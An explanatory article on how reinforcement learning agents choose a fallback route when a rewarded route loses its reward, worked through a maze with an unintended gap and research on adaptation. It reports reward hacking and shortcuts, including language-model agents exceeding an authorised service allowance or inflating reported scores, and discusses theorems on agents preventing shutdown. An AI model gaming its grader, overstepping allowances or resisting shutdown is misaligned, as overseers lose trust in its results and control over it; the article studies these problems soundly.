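# Shortcut behaviour in reinforcement learning agents when a rewarded route is removed

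## What does it mean to remove a rewarded route?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program adjusts its behaviour to earn more numerical rewards, without being told which actions are right. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and industrial controllers, and to improve the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

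Most tasks can be completed in more than one way, and often several of those ways earn a reward. Sometimes the designer changes the reward so that one of them no longer earns it. The agent may then switch to the way the designer intended, or to another that is still rewarded, including one that leaves out part of the task.

### Basic concepts

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state (in a maze, its position) and takes an action (a move in one direction). The environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability, so the agent can act differently each time it is in the same state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting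 state to a terminal state, after which the agent begins again.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes the environment as a standard Markov decision process, M = (S, A, T, γ, P₀, R). S and A are the sets of states and actions, and P₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. T gives the probability of each possible next state after an action, and R gives the reward for taking an action in a state. A designer can change R without changing T, so that the agent can still do everything it could before and only the rewards differ.

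Training aims at the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end and generally encourages agents to reach their goals sooner. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 when it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 when it takes 17.

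The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. The entrance of a maze has a higher value for an agent that knows a way out than for one that wanders.

Many current agents learn by policy-gradient training, in which the agent plays a batch of episodes and the algorithm then makes actions that led to a better return than expected more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive for large changes to the policy in any one update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, samples several answers to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable, so it needs no learned estimate of value.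 According to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), engineers commonly run PPO with a discount factor below 1 and often run GRPO with a discount factor of exactly 1, at which delay alone does not reduce the return.

### A maze with three routes

In an example maze, the exit room has two doors. Route A follows a short open corridor to the near door and takes 4 steps. Route B follows a long corridor around a wall to the far door and takes 20 steps. The designer overlooked a gap in the wall. Route C goes through this gap, joins the last stretch of the long corridor and reaches the far door after 6 steps. Entering the exit room by either door ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, and the maze has no other rewards or penalties. The reward depends only on the door, so Route C earns the same 10 as Route B.

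An agent that trains in this maze with a discount factor below 1 will tend to learn A, because the same reward of 10 is worth more the sooner it comes. The designer then sets the reward at the near door to zero, perhaps because other traffic now needs the short corridor, and expects the agent to go the long way round. A is now a removed route, which means the agent can still walk it and end the episode at the near door, but no longer receives the 10.

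| Route | Steps | Reward before | Reward after | Standing with the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0 | Acceptable before the change, unwanted after it |
| C | 6 | 10 | 10 | Never intended |
| B | 20 | 10 | 10 | The intended alternative |

Researchers run similar experiments. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), agents learned to find a reward in a small grid with two possible goal locations. After 10,000 episodes, the experimenters moved the reward to the other location and gave the agents another 10,000 episodes to relearn. The three-route maze differs in that B and C gave a reward of 10 all along, and an agent that had settled on A early might hardly have tried either.

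Real tasks are also harder to inspect than the maze, where anyone can list the routes and their rewards. The designer of a game or a coding environment seldom has such a list, and C exists in the example because the designer's list was incomplete.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Removing the reward for A changes the reward function R but not the transition function T. Blocking the short corridor changes T instead, and the reward for A no longer matters. On a removed route, the agent takes all 4 steps and the episode ends without the reward. On a blocked route, the agent reaches the obstacle with time left in the episode and may find another way out during the same attempt.

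Psychologists also distinguish between changing a reward and changing the path to it. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a 2017 experiment in which people learned a two-step task for money. In one condition, the experimenters changed the payoffs at the end. In the other, they kept the payoffs the same and swapped the paths leading to them. The best first choice changed in both conditions, but a learner that keeps separate estimates of rewards and paths has to correct its reward estimates in the first condition and its path estimates in the second.

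Penalising a route subtracts from its reward, and the effect depends on the amount. A penalty of 10 on A has the same result as removing its reward. A penalty of 1 leaves A with a reward of 9, and an agent with a low enough discount factor would still take it because that reward comes first. A penalty of 15 makes A worse than never reaching the exit. Reports that an experimenter "discouraged" a route are therefore hard to interpret unless they give the size of the penalty and the rewards of the other routes.

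The fourth change is the repair of a faulty grader. The grader is whatever program, model or person decides how much reward an episode earns. Suppose the designer discovers the gap and makes the far door reward only agents that have gone round the wall. C loses its 10, while A and B are unaffected. For the learning algorithm, this is the same sort of event as the removal of A's reward, since the same actions now earn less. The designer's position is different, because C's reward, unlike A's, was a mistake from the beginning, and a grader with one such mistake may well contain others.

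The designer could also brick up the gap and leave the grader unchanged. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two remedies in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. If the reward is flawed, the designer generally has to revise what the agent earns reward for. If the environment permits something it should not, the designer usually has to fix the bug or enforce a constraint that had been left implicit. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. Neither remedy is certain to be final. In some of the anecdotes, agents found a new exploit after researchers had closed an earlier one.

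### Frozen, trained further, or trained from scratch

An agent's behaviour after any of these changes also depends on whether it is still learning. A frozen agent keeps the policy it had when the change was made, so its behaviour shows what it had already learned. An agent that keeps training starts from its old policy and adjusts to the new rewards. An agent trained from scratch under the new reward has never earned anything on A, so its behaviour shows what the new reward produces without that history.

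Comparing the retrained agent with the newcomer separates the effects of earlier training from those of the new reward. If both end up on C, the new reward leads there whether or not the agent ever learned A. If the newcomer finds B and only the retrained agent takes C, something in the retrained agent's earlier training made C easier to reach, for instance a habit of staying near the maze entrance.

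Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, show that the measured effect of a change depends heavily on whether the agent is frozen or keeps training. They trained SpireZero, an agent that uses PPO, to play the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, with a separate copy for each playable character, and followed the copies through real updates by the game's developers. One update changed 57 cards, 69 relics and 35 monsters. When the researchers tested the frozen agents on the new version, win rates fell by up to 10 percentage points. When they let training continue, the agents recovered within three to five hours, using about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had required. The 3% figure compares only the amount of experience used, so it doesn't show which cards an agent trained from scratch under the new rules would have come to prefer.

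### Shortcuts and legitimate fast routes

A shortcut here means a route that earns reward while skipping something the designer required, whether or not the route is fast. Before the change, route A was the fastest way out of the maze, but it was legitimate because it skipped nothing. Route C is a shortcut even though it is slower than A, because the designer meant the agent to go round the wall.

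Researchers use the word "shortcut" in different ways. *SLAP* (2025), a paper on robot planning, uses it for a newly learned movement that gets a robot from one stage of a task to another, such as slapping obstacles out of a target area while holding a block. The movement saves time and the robot still completes the task, so by the definition above it is a fast route rather than a shortcut.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, uses the word in the stricter sense and gives it a form that a program can check. Shen built tasks for language-model agents, which were then trained with GRPO, and required two properties of every task. The agent must be able to reach the basic goal while keeping to all the stated requirements. And the best run that keeps to them must earn strictly less than the best run that breaks them:

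best reward within the requirements < best reward outside them

In the maze, this condition applies to discounted return instead of reward. While A was rewarded, it was the best permitted route and two steps shorter than C, so the gap in the wall did no harm. After the designer withdrew the reward for A, the best permitted route was B, which is 14 steps longer than C. This made C, a previously unused loophole, the route with the highest discounted return, even though the designer had not changed C or the gap.

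A shortcut can produce genuine results. In one group of Shen's tasks, the agent could use an outside service beyond its authorised allowance, and the extra calls produced real additional work. In another group, it could raise its reported score while the actual work declined. Both are shortcuts because they break a requirement stated in the instructions. In the maze, the requirement was implicit because the designer did not know about the gap. An implicit requirement still counts, but it is harder to check and easier to dispute afterwards.

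Reward hacking is a wider term that means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. It includes behaviour that is not quick. Devidze repeats a textbook example of a robot that is rewarded for collecting rubbish and learns to make more rubbish to collect.

### What the agent may do next

The route an agent settles on after its former route has lost its reward is its fallback route. An agent may also fail to settle on one. In the maze there are five possibilities:

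- It persists with A, reaching the near door in 4 steps and earning nothing.
- It gives up A without completing anything else, and moves about aimlessly until the episode runs out of time.
- It switches to B, as the designer hoped.
- It switches to C, the quickest route that still pays.
- It ends the episode early, or does nothing, because trying has become more costly than stopping.

In the maze as described, steps don't reduce the score, so the agent gains nothing by ending early. If each step took away 1 point, the agent would score −4 by leaving through the unrewarded near door and 10 − 20 = −10 by taking the intended route. Penalties can have a similar effect. In a controlled comparison in *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero in every repetition.

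An agent can show more than one of these outcomes, either across episodes or as training continues. A stochastic policy may take A in six episodes out of ten and C in the other four, and an agent that persists on the first day of further training may have switched by the second. A useful experiment report therefore gives the share of episodes that ended in each way and the amount of training since the change.

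Designers worry most about a switch to C, and discounting gives a reason to expect it. This is only a tendency, though, and experiments have to test it. An agent cannot switch to C if it has never found the gap, and C offers no higher return than B when delay does not reduce the return.

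## Why is the quickest remaining route often the one that pays most?

After the designer stops rewarding the near door in the example maze, routes C and B still give the same reward of 10, but an agent that discounts its rewards gets a higher return from C because the reward comes sooner. This difference is built into the return that training maximises, so it exists before the agent has learned anything. The calculations below assume that the agent can compare every route and takes the one with the highest return. A real agent can compare only the routes it has tried, so its choice also depends on how likely it is to find each one.

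### Discounting

Suppose a route takes d steps and pays R on the last of them, with nothing along the way. A reward on the first step counts in full, so from the entrance the route is worth

value = R × γ^(d−1)

With a discount factor of 0.95, route A was worth 10 × 0.95³ = 8.57 before its reward was removed. Route C is worth 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.74 and route B is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁹ = 3.77. Without A's reward, C is the optimal route, worth about twice as much as B.

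B would need a reward of 10 ÷ 0.95¹⁴, or about 20.5, to match C. The exponent is the number of extra steps B takes, so a route of 114 steps would be at the same disadvantage against one of 100. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, B would need only about 11.5.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this effect a "length tax". They trained language-model agents to complete tasks across several software applications, and calculated how much credit each turn of an attempt received. With a discount factor of 0.95, one extra turn that changes nothing reduces the discounted value of all later rewards by 5%. In groups of attempts that all succeeded at the same task, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups, depending on model size. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts without discounting, the figure fell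 to between 5% and 16%.

### A cost for each step

Designers can also encourage speed by subtracting a small amount c for every step. Without discounting, a route is then worth R − c × d. With c = 0.2, A was worth 9.2, C is worth 8.8 and B is worth 6.0, the same order as before.

| Route | Steps | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.99 | Cost of 0.2 per step | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
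| A, while it still paid | 4 | 8.57 | 9.70 | 9.2 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 7.74 | 9.51 | 8.8 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 3.77 | 8.26 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Reward at which B would equal C | | 20.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 10 |

In *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Li (2019) formulates the classic shortest-path problem by setting the reward for following a link in a network to minus that link's cost, with a discount factor of 1. The policy with the highest return therefore follows the path with the lowest total cost. That path may begin with a high-cost link, and in Li's example it does not include the starting point's nearest neighbour.

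When the discount factor γ is close to 1, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward R by about (1 − γ) × R. With a reward of 10, a penalty of 0.2 per step therefore has about the same effect as a discount factor of 0.98. The two methods differ when the size of the reward changes. If C's reward were 100 instead of 10, B would still need about twice C's reward to match it under a discount factor of 0.95. Under a penalty of 0.2 per step, B would need only 102.8, so the agent would have little incentive to prefer the faster route.

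Some current training rewards mix the two forms. *Bench2Robust* (2026), on agents that use software tools, multiplies the reward for a completed task by a factor that falls by 0.02 for every step beyond the twelfth, down to a floor of 0.3, so a 6-step route would keep its full reward and a 20-step route would keep 84%. *WebSeer* (2025), on agents that search the web, discounts the reward exponentially with the number of times the agent submits an answer, so the "quickest" route is the one with the fewest submissions, however long each one takes.

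### With neither discounting nor a step cost

If the discount factor is 1 and steps carry no penalty, C and B both return 10, so the objective favours neither speed nor the intended route. An agent that always takes C, one that always takes B and one that picks between them at random all get the maximum return. The policy that training produces then depends on the agent's earlier habits and on what it happens to try.

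Most language-model training does not discount later rewards. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1.

In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of lowering the discount factor. They trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess the environment reported whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time, which takes about 5.6 guesses. Lower discount factors reduced the number of turns the agent took, bringing it closer to that figure. In this game, the quickest method is also the one a designer would want. In the maze, the same pressure leads the agent to the gap in the wall, because the calculation includes only rewards and steps, not the designer's unstated requirement.

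### Time limits and repeated episodes

A time limit favours faster routes even when the discount factor is 1 and steps carry no penalty, because any reward that would arrive after the limit doesn't count towards the return. If episodes in the maze end after 15 steps, C is the only route that still yields a reward, because B takes too long.

A longer limit can have a similar effect on an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose the limit is 20 steps and the agent has a 5% chance of wasting each step. It can finish B only if it wastes none, which happens about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). On C it has 14 steps to spare and almost always finishes. The expected rewards are about 3.6 for B and 10 for C, a wider gap than a discount factor of 0.95 produces.

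Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a time limit can change which goal an agent prefers. They built a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of -1, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to go to the closest goal if it could reach it in time, and otherwise to stay still. Another agent, trained with a learning rule that treated the limit as an interruption and counted the reward expected afterwards, learned to head for the goal worth 50.

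Time limits can also make risky actions worthwhile. In another of their tasks, a car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should always wait. With only nine steps left to cover the nine places, waiting succeeds about 0.2% of the time and overtaking about 13%. An agent trained with PPO and given the remaining time as input learned to adjust its choices accordingly.

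For language models, the usual limit is a maximum answer length, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes training with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counting unfinished answers as wrong. Token efficiency improved by 71%, but accuracy on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, fell by 4.1 points. More than 75% of the answers to AIME problems exceeded the limit, compared with 15% on an easier test. In *PAEC* (2026), with a limit of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of answers ran over at the start of training, and this share then fell rapidly. A length cap can therefore push a system to finish quickly even when its discount factor is 1. Liu and colleagues note that engineers using GRPO for multi-turn tasks have adjusted the maximum number of turns for this purpose.

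Repeating episodes strengthens the incentive to take the quicker route if the agent maximises its average reward per step over a long period. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this kind of objective, with the average taken over an infinite horizon. If the agent returns to the entrance immediately after each exit, C yields 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 per step and B yields 0.5. B's reward would have to be 33.3 to match C, which is more than in any of the earlier calculations. A delay between episodes weakens the effect. With a 100-step delay, C would yield 0.094 per step and B 0.083. Repetition adds no incentive for an agent that maximises the return of each episode separately.

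### When it pays to stop early

The fastest way to end an episode may be to leave the maze without a reward. Suppose B is the only route that still leads to a reward, the reward is 3, and each step carries a penalty of 0.2. B takes 20 steps, so its penalties total 4 and its return is −1. If the agent can leave after one step, its return is −0.2. Leaving is then the best available policy, so further training will not improve on it.

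Discounting alone cannot produce this result. It shrinks a positive reward but never turns it negative, so B would remain better than an exit with no reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer discounting to step penalties in language models, since a model under a step penalty may cut its answer short instead of solving the problem. But Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* that a model whose policy changes too fast under discounting can also learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. To prevent this, they added a penalty for moving far from a recent copy of the policy.

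A reward for brevity can lead to a similar outcome. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a length-based reward, that kept shortening its answers until its reasoning section was empty. Performance was stable for the first 200 training steps, then declined as the answers got shorter.

Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour, can have the same problem. In one common form, a second network scores how closely each action resembles the expert's, and that score is the agent's reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that if the score is always negative, the agent tends to end the episode as soon as possible. It may complete the task to do this, or it may end the episode another way if that is faster.

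In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises expected reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to terminate it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Because no rewards follow termination, it is worth exactly 0, which is less than a future of positive rewards and more than a future of negative ones.

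The result depends on the value of termination staying at 0 while the other rewards shift. If the designer gives the terminated state its own reward and shifts it with the rest, the agent's preference does not change. The researchers also caution that agents that can be built in practice may behave differently. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a simple pair of test tasks for practical algorithms. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so ending early is the worst choice in the first and the best in the second.

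Elliott Thornley later proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone shuts them down. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, its behaviour depends on a comparison instead of the sign of the rewards: it prevents shutdown if it prefers what it expects from carrying on, and causes shutdown if it prefers what it expects from stopping. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to drawing broad conclusions from this result, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may go badly, and an agent that takes the request into account may come to prefer stopping.

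### When the quickest route loses

C stops being optimal if another route gives enough reward to make up for the delay. The last row of the table gives the amounts for the maze, and a designer can change the rewards to favour B. The reward may also grow because the episode lasts longer. Thorstad discusses a grid in which an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Standard agents tend to press the button because they can then collect two coins instead of one. A bonus for each step has a similar effect. If every step in the maze added 0.2 to the reward instead of subtracting it, B would be worth 14 and C 11.2 without discounting, and an agent that wandered before leaving would earn even more.

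Risk can also make a quick route the worse choice. Suppose the gap in the wall is sometimes impassable, and an agent that gets stuck there earns nothing. C is still better if it works more than 49% of the time with a discount factor of 0.95, or more than 87% of the time with a discount factor of 0.99. Without discounting or a step cost, any risk makes B better.

Ayoub and colleagues derived a general form of this trade-off for tasks that pay 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful attempts take L steps on average, its value when the discount factor is close to 1 is approximately

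value ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

They proved that for any finite set of policies there is a threshold below 1 such that, if the discount factor is above it, the best policy is the shortest of those with the highest success rate. Below the threshold, a shorter policy that fails more often may be best. In their experiments, moderate discounting cut one language model's average answer on school mathematics problems from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. With another model, stronger discounting shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy. "Success" in the theorem means whatever the grader rewards, so C and B are equally successful, and a carefully chosen discount factor still selects C.

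A discount factor that is too low for the task can lead an agent to skip necessary work. When Ma and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 1, its average attempt at a hard task fell from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate on these tasks fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model trained with a lower discount factor on the correctness reward quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer.

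Finally, the quickest route is not the best choice if the agent can collect a reward repeatedly without finishing. Suppose a token worth 1 lies beside the maze entrance and reappears, so the agent can collect it every two steps indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.95, the tokens are worth 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95²) = 9.74, more than C is worth or A was. Even with a limit of 20 steps, the agent would do best to collect seven tokens and then use its last six steps to leave by C, for a total of 8.77.

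Marklund and colleagues describe several agents that learned to keep collecting rewards instead of completing their task. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course drove in circles to hit the same ones again and did not complete the lap. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, circled the goal without reaching it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder instead of using it to reach a key. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

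Language models can behave similarly when they earn partial credit for intermediate steps. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), they often repeat early steps of an argument that are known to earn credit. That paper's training reward subtracts 0.3 if the model repeats itself without reaching the exact answer. *Bench2Robust* gives no reward to an agent that makes the same call four or more times.

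## What does a trained agent do when the reward first disappears?

Once the designer stops rewarding route A, route C has the highest discounted return in the maze, but the agent's policy still reflects the old rewards. On its first attempt, the agent sets off along A as before. To switch, it has to find out that A is no longer rewarded, apply that information to its choice of route at the entrance, and have some estimate of what the other routes are worth.

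A frozen agent cannot adjust to the change, as SpireZero's lower win rate after game updates showed. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) compares agents in a maze where a gate on the current route closes. The frozen agent kept heading for the closed gate and failed. An agent that could update its knowledge recovered once the gate came into view, and did so sooner when it could see farther.

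An agent may notice a closed gate from a distance, but a removed reward is harder to notice because the short corridor looks the same until the agent reaches the near door.

### How the missing reward changes the agent's estimates

A model-free agent learns the values of its actions directly from experience and keeps no separate record of where they lead. One common version stores an estimate for each step of a route and corrects it after taking that step:

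new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward + 0.95 × estimate for the next step − old estimate)

Here 0.95 is the discount factor and ½ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. On the first unrewarded walk along A, only the estimate for the last step falls, because the earlier steps still lead to steps that look as good as before. On the second walk, the estimate for the third step falls too, and the correction continues to move back one step per walk.

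| Unrewarded walks so far | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.57 | 9.03 | 9.50 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 8.57 | 9.03 | 9.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 8.57 | 9.03 | 7.13 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 7.90 | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 8.04 | 6.20 | 2.97 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 6.97 | 4.51 | 1.78 | 0.31 |

At the entrance, only the estimate for step 1 matters, and it does not change until the fourth walk. An agent with an accurate estimate for C (7.74) switches to C after five unrewarded walks. If B (3.77) is the only alternative it has learned, it switches after eight. An agent that has tried neither may keep walking A until random exploration leads it to another route.

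Some model-free methods pass each correction back along the whole recent path, so they need fewer walks, but those walks must still start at the entrance. If every episode started beside the near door, the agent's estimate for step 1 would stay at 8.57 even after a thousand unrewarded episodes. Similarly, PPO training makes the first move along A less probable only after the agent has made attempts from the entrance that earn less reward than expected.

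A second kind of learner stores a successor representation, a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward at each state separately and multiplies the two to get a value. From the entrance, the discounted expectation of reaching the near door is 0.95³ = 0.857, and multiplying by the reward of 10 gives the same 8.57 as before. When the estimated reward at the door falls to 5 after one unrewarded walk, the value of A at the entrance immediately falls to 4.29.

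*Reward Bases* describes this recalculation as trivial once the agent has stored its expected visits, but those expectations describe the old policy. If the agent used to turn back from the long corridor and take A instead, it still expects the long corridor to lead to the near door. The long corridor therefore looks as worthless as A, and the agent hasn't learned which route is better. Madarasz (2019), in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, explains that an agent in this position may keep visiting old reward locations or take poor routes to new ones, because its table holds little information about states that were not on the way to earlier rewards.

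A model-based planner stores the immediate result of each action and the reward in each state. When it records that the near door no longer gives a reward, it can recalculate the values of all routes without moving, working back from both doors to the entrance. It then takes C if its model includes the gap in the wall, and B if it does not. Because it can recalculate this way, it adapts better than the other learners and can also reach the shortcut soonest.

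Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, tested these differences in simulated mazes. A successor learner that had explored at random immediately found the shortest path to a newly placed reward. It failed when a barrier blocked its usual path, because only the expectations stored beside the barrier changed. It also failed when a larger reward appeared in a place it avoided under its old policy. The researchers found no parameter settings that fixed either failure.

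Replaying stored experience between attempts fixed both failures. After 10,000 replayed samples, the successor learner solved all three tasks. With too little replay, it solved only the first, and an ordinary model-free learner solved none. An agent's response to a removed reward can depend on how much computation it does between attempts, as well as on what it has seen.

### Detours in rats and people

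The mazes in these simulations come from psychology. In the 1930s, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats learn three paths of different lengths to food and then blocked the shortest, to see whether the rats would choose the next shortest.

In *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017) tested people on a detour task in a grid of 28 squares. Participants earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for most moves, but they lost many more on some squares. In the first experiment, the shortest path took six moves and crossed a square where participants lost 75 points four times out of five. The best path took eight moves. After participants had learned the grid, the experimenters blocked the best path on about a third of the trials.

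Seventeen of the 19 participants reliably switched to the second-best path, which took ten moves, even though a six-move path was still open. From the point where the two detours split, the longer one had an expected score of 48 points, compared with 38.8 for the shorter one. In a harder version with 36 participants, 27 found the best detour, 7 took the next best and 2 did not replan. Of the 12 models the researchers compared, model-based learning explained the choices best. However, the researchers had blocked a route rather than removed its reward.

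In other experiments, people discover a change separately from making the choice it should affect. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one, similar to the two-step task for money, in which the rewards for two sequences of pictures were swapped. Participants saw only the later part of each sequence, followed by its new reward. They then chose between the two starting pictures, which they had not seen since the swap.

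### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a test for software agents on the same principle, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, later simplified it. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, far apart. At first T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, and nothing else pays anything. T1 lies inside a small zone with a one-way boundary, so an agent that enters the zone cannot leave before the episode ends. Training has three phases:

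1. Episodes start anywhere, and the agent trains until it has learned to head for T1 from most places.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1, and every training episode starts inside the zone around T1. The agent sees the new reward repeatedly but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. T1 still pays 1, and episodes start anywhere again.

The original grid used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward twice as large was worth up to 22 extra steps. T1 was therefore the better target from most squares in Phase 1, and T2 was better from most squares after the change.

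The experimenters periodically pause learning and measure the agent's average return from starting points all over the environment. In the 2022 version, an agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. The original version measured how much extra training the agent needed in Phase 3. Wan and colleagues dropped that measure because most learning methods improve once they can gather experience everywhere, whether or not they use a model. The test is inconclusive if an agent never masters Phase 1.

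LoCA differs from the three-route maze in two ways. First, T1 keeps some of its reward, so an agent that persists earns 1 and an agent that wanders earns 0. In the maze both would earn nothing, so an experimenter would have to record the agent's path to tell them apart. Second, LoCA has no shortcut, because both ends are legitimate. Passing the test therefore shows that an agent can switch, but not that it would switch to the route a designer intended.

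Wan and colleagues first ran the test on simple learners that keep a separate table entry for every state. In their grid, a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. The three planners they compared performed about equally well in Phase 1.

| Method | How it learns | Behaviour in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | Predicts one step ahead and updates the values of randomly chosen states | Switches to T2 and reaches the best return |
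| Planner 2 | Predicts one step ahead and updates only the value of the current state | Mostly moves back and forth and earns 0 |
| Planner 3 | Predicts two steps ahead and updates the values of randomly chosen states | Mostly moves back and forth and earns 0 |
| Sarsa(λ) | Model-free | Still heads for T1 and earns 1 |

Sarsa(λ), the model-free method, earned more reward than two of the planners by continuing to behave as it had before. Planner 2 failed because it updated values only inside the zone, where all its training now took place. Squares just outside the zone kept their old high values, which probably explains why the agent moved back and forth. It would approach the zone, reach a point where the next square had a low value, retreat to a square that still had a high one, and approach again.

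Planner 3 failed because a prediction two steps ahead depends on what the agent does at the second step. Its model still assumed the agent would follow the Phase 1 policy, and nothing in Phase 2 corrected this outside the zone. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same problem in 2020. In their tests, looking farther ahead helped an agent learn a single task but made it much slower to leave an outdated route. They scored methods by regret, which measures how much training an agent needs before it reliably reaches the better end (lower is better). On a single task, a five-step model scored 34.5 and a one-step model 43.0. After the local change, the five-step model scored 34.8 and the one-step model 1.7.

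### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Between 2020 and 2022, the same two groups of researchers tested three prominent planning systems built on neural networks. Van Seijen and colleagues tested the first, MuZero, which had achieved the best results of its time on Atari games. They used a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill. T1 was the hilltop and T2 was a near-stop at the bottom. MuZero's best regret score was 2.2, compared with 7.3 for the model-free Sarsa(λ) and 0 for an ideal planner. MuZero needed less retraining than Sarsa(λ), but the local information alone was not enough to make it switch. The second system, PlaNet, got no score because it could not learn the task.

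Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets, using only camera images. Both systems learned Phase 1 and failed Phase 2. The failure came from the replay buffer, which stores the past experience used to train their models. DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at T1 while the old experience stayed in the buffer. If the researchers emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with random behaviour, the model learned the new reward at T1 but no longer predicted the rewards elsewhere correctly. Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

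The researchers identified four causes of failure: updating values only where the agent currently is, predictions that assume the old policy, outdated experience, and forgetting. They suggested that the first partly explains MuZero's result. A simpler planner that used linear functions instead of neural networks avoided all four problems and adapted well in Mountain Car.

### Later methods and recent work

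Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed which experience the agent discards. A full replay buffer ordinarily drops its oldest entry, but theirs drops the oldest entry from the same neighbourhood as the new one, so new experience near T1 replaces outdated experience there and leaves the record of T2 intact. With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best return in Phase 2. With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2 still estimated the reward at T1 to be about 2.5 at the end of Phase 2. The actual reward at T2 was only 2, so the old target still looked better by the agent's own estimates.

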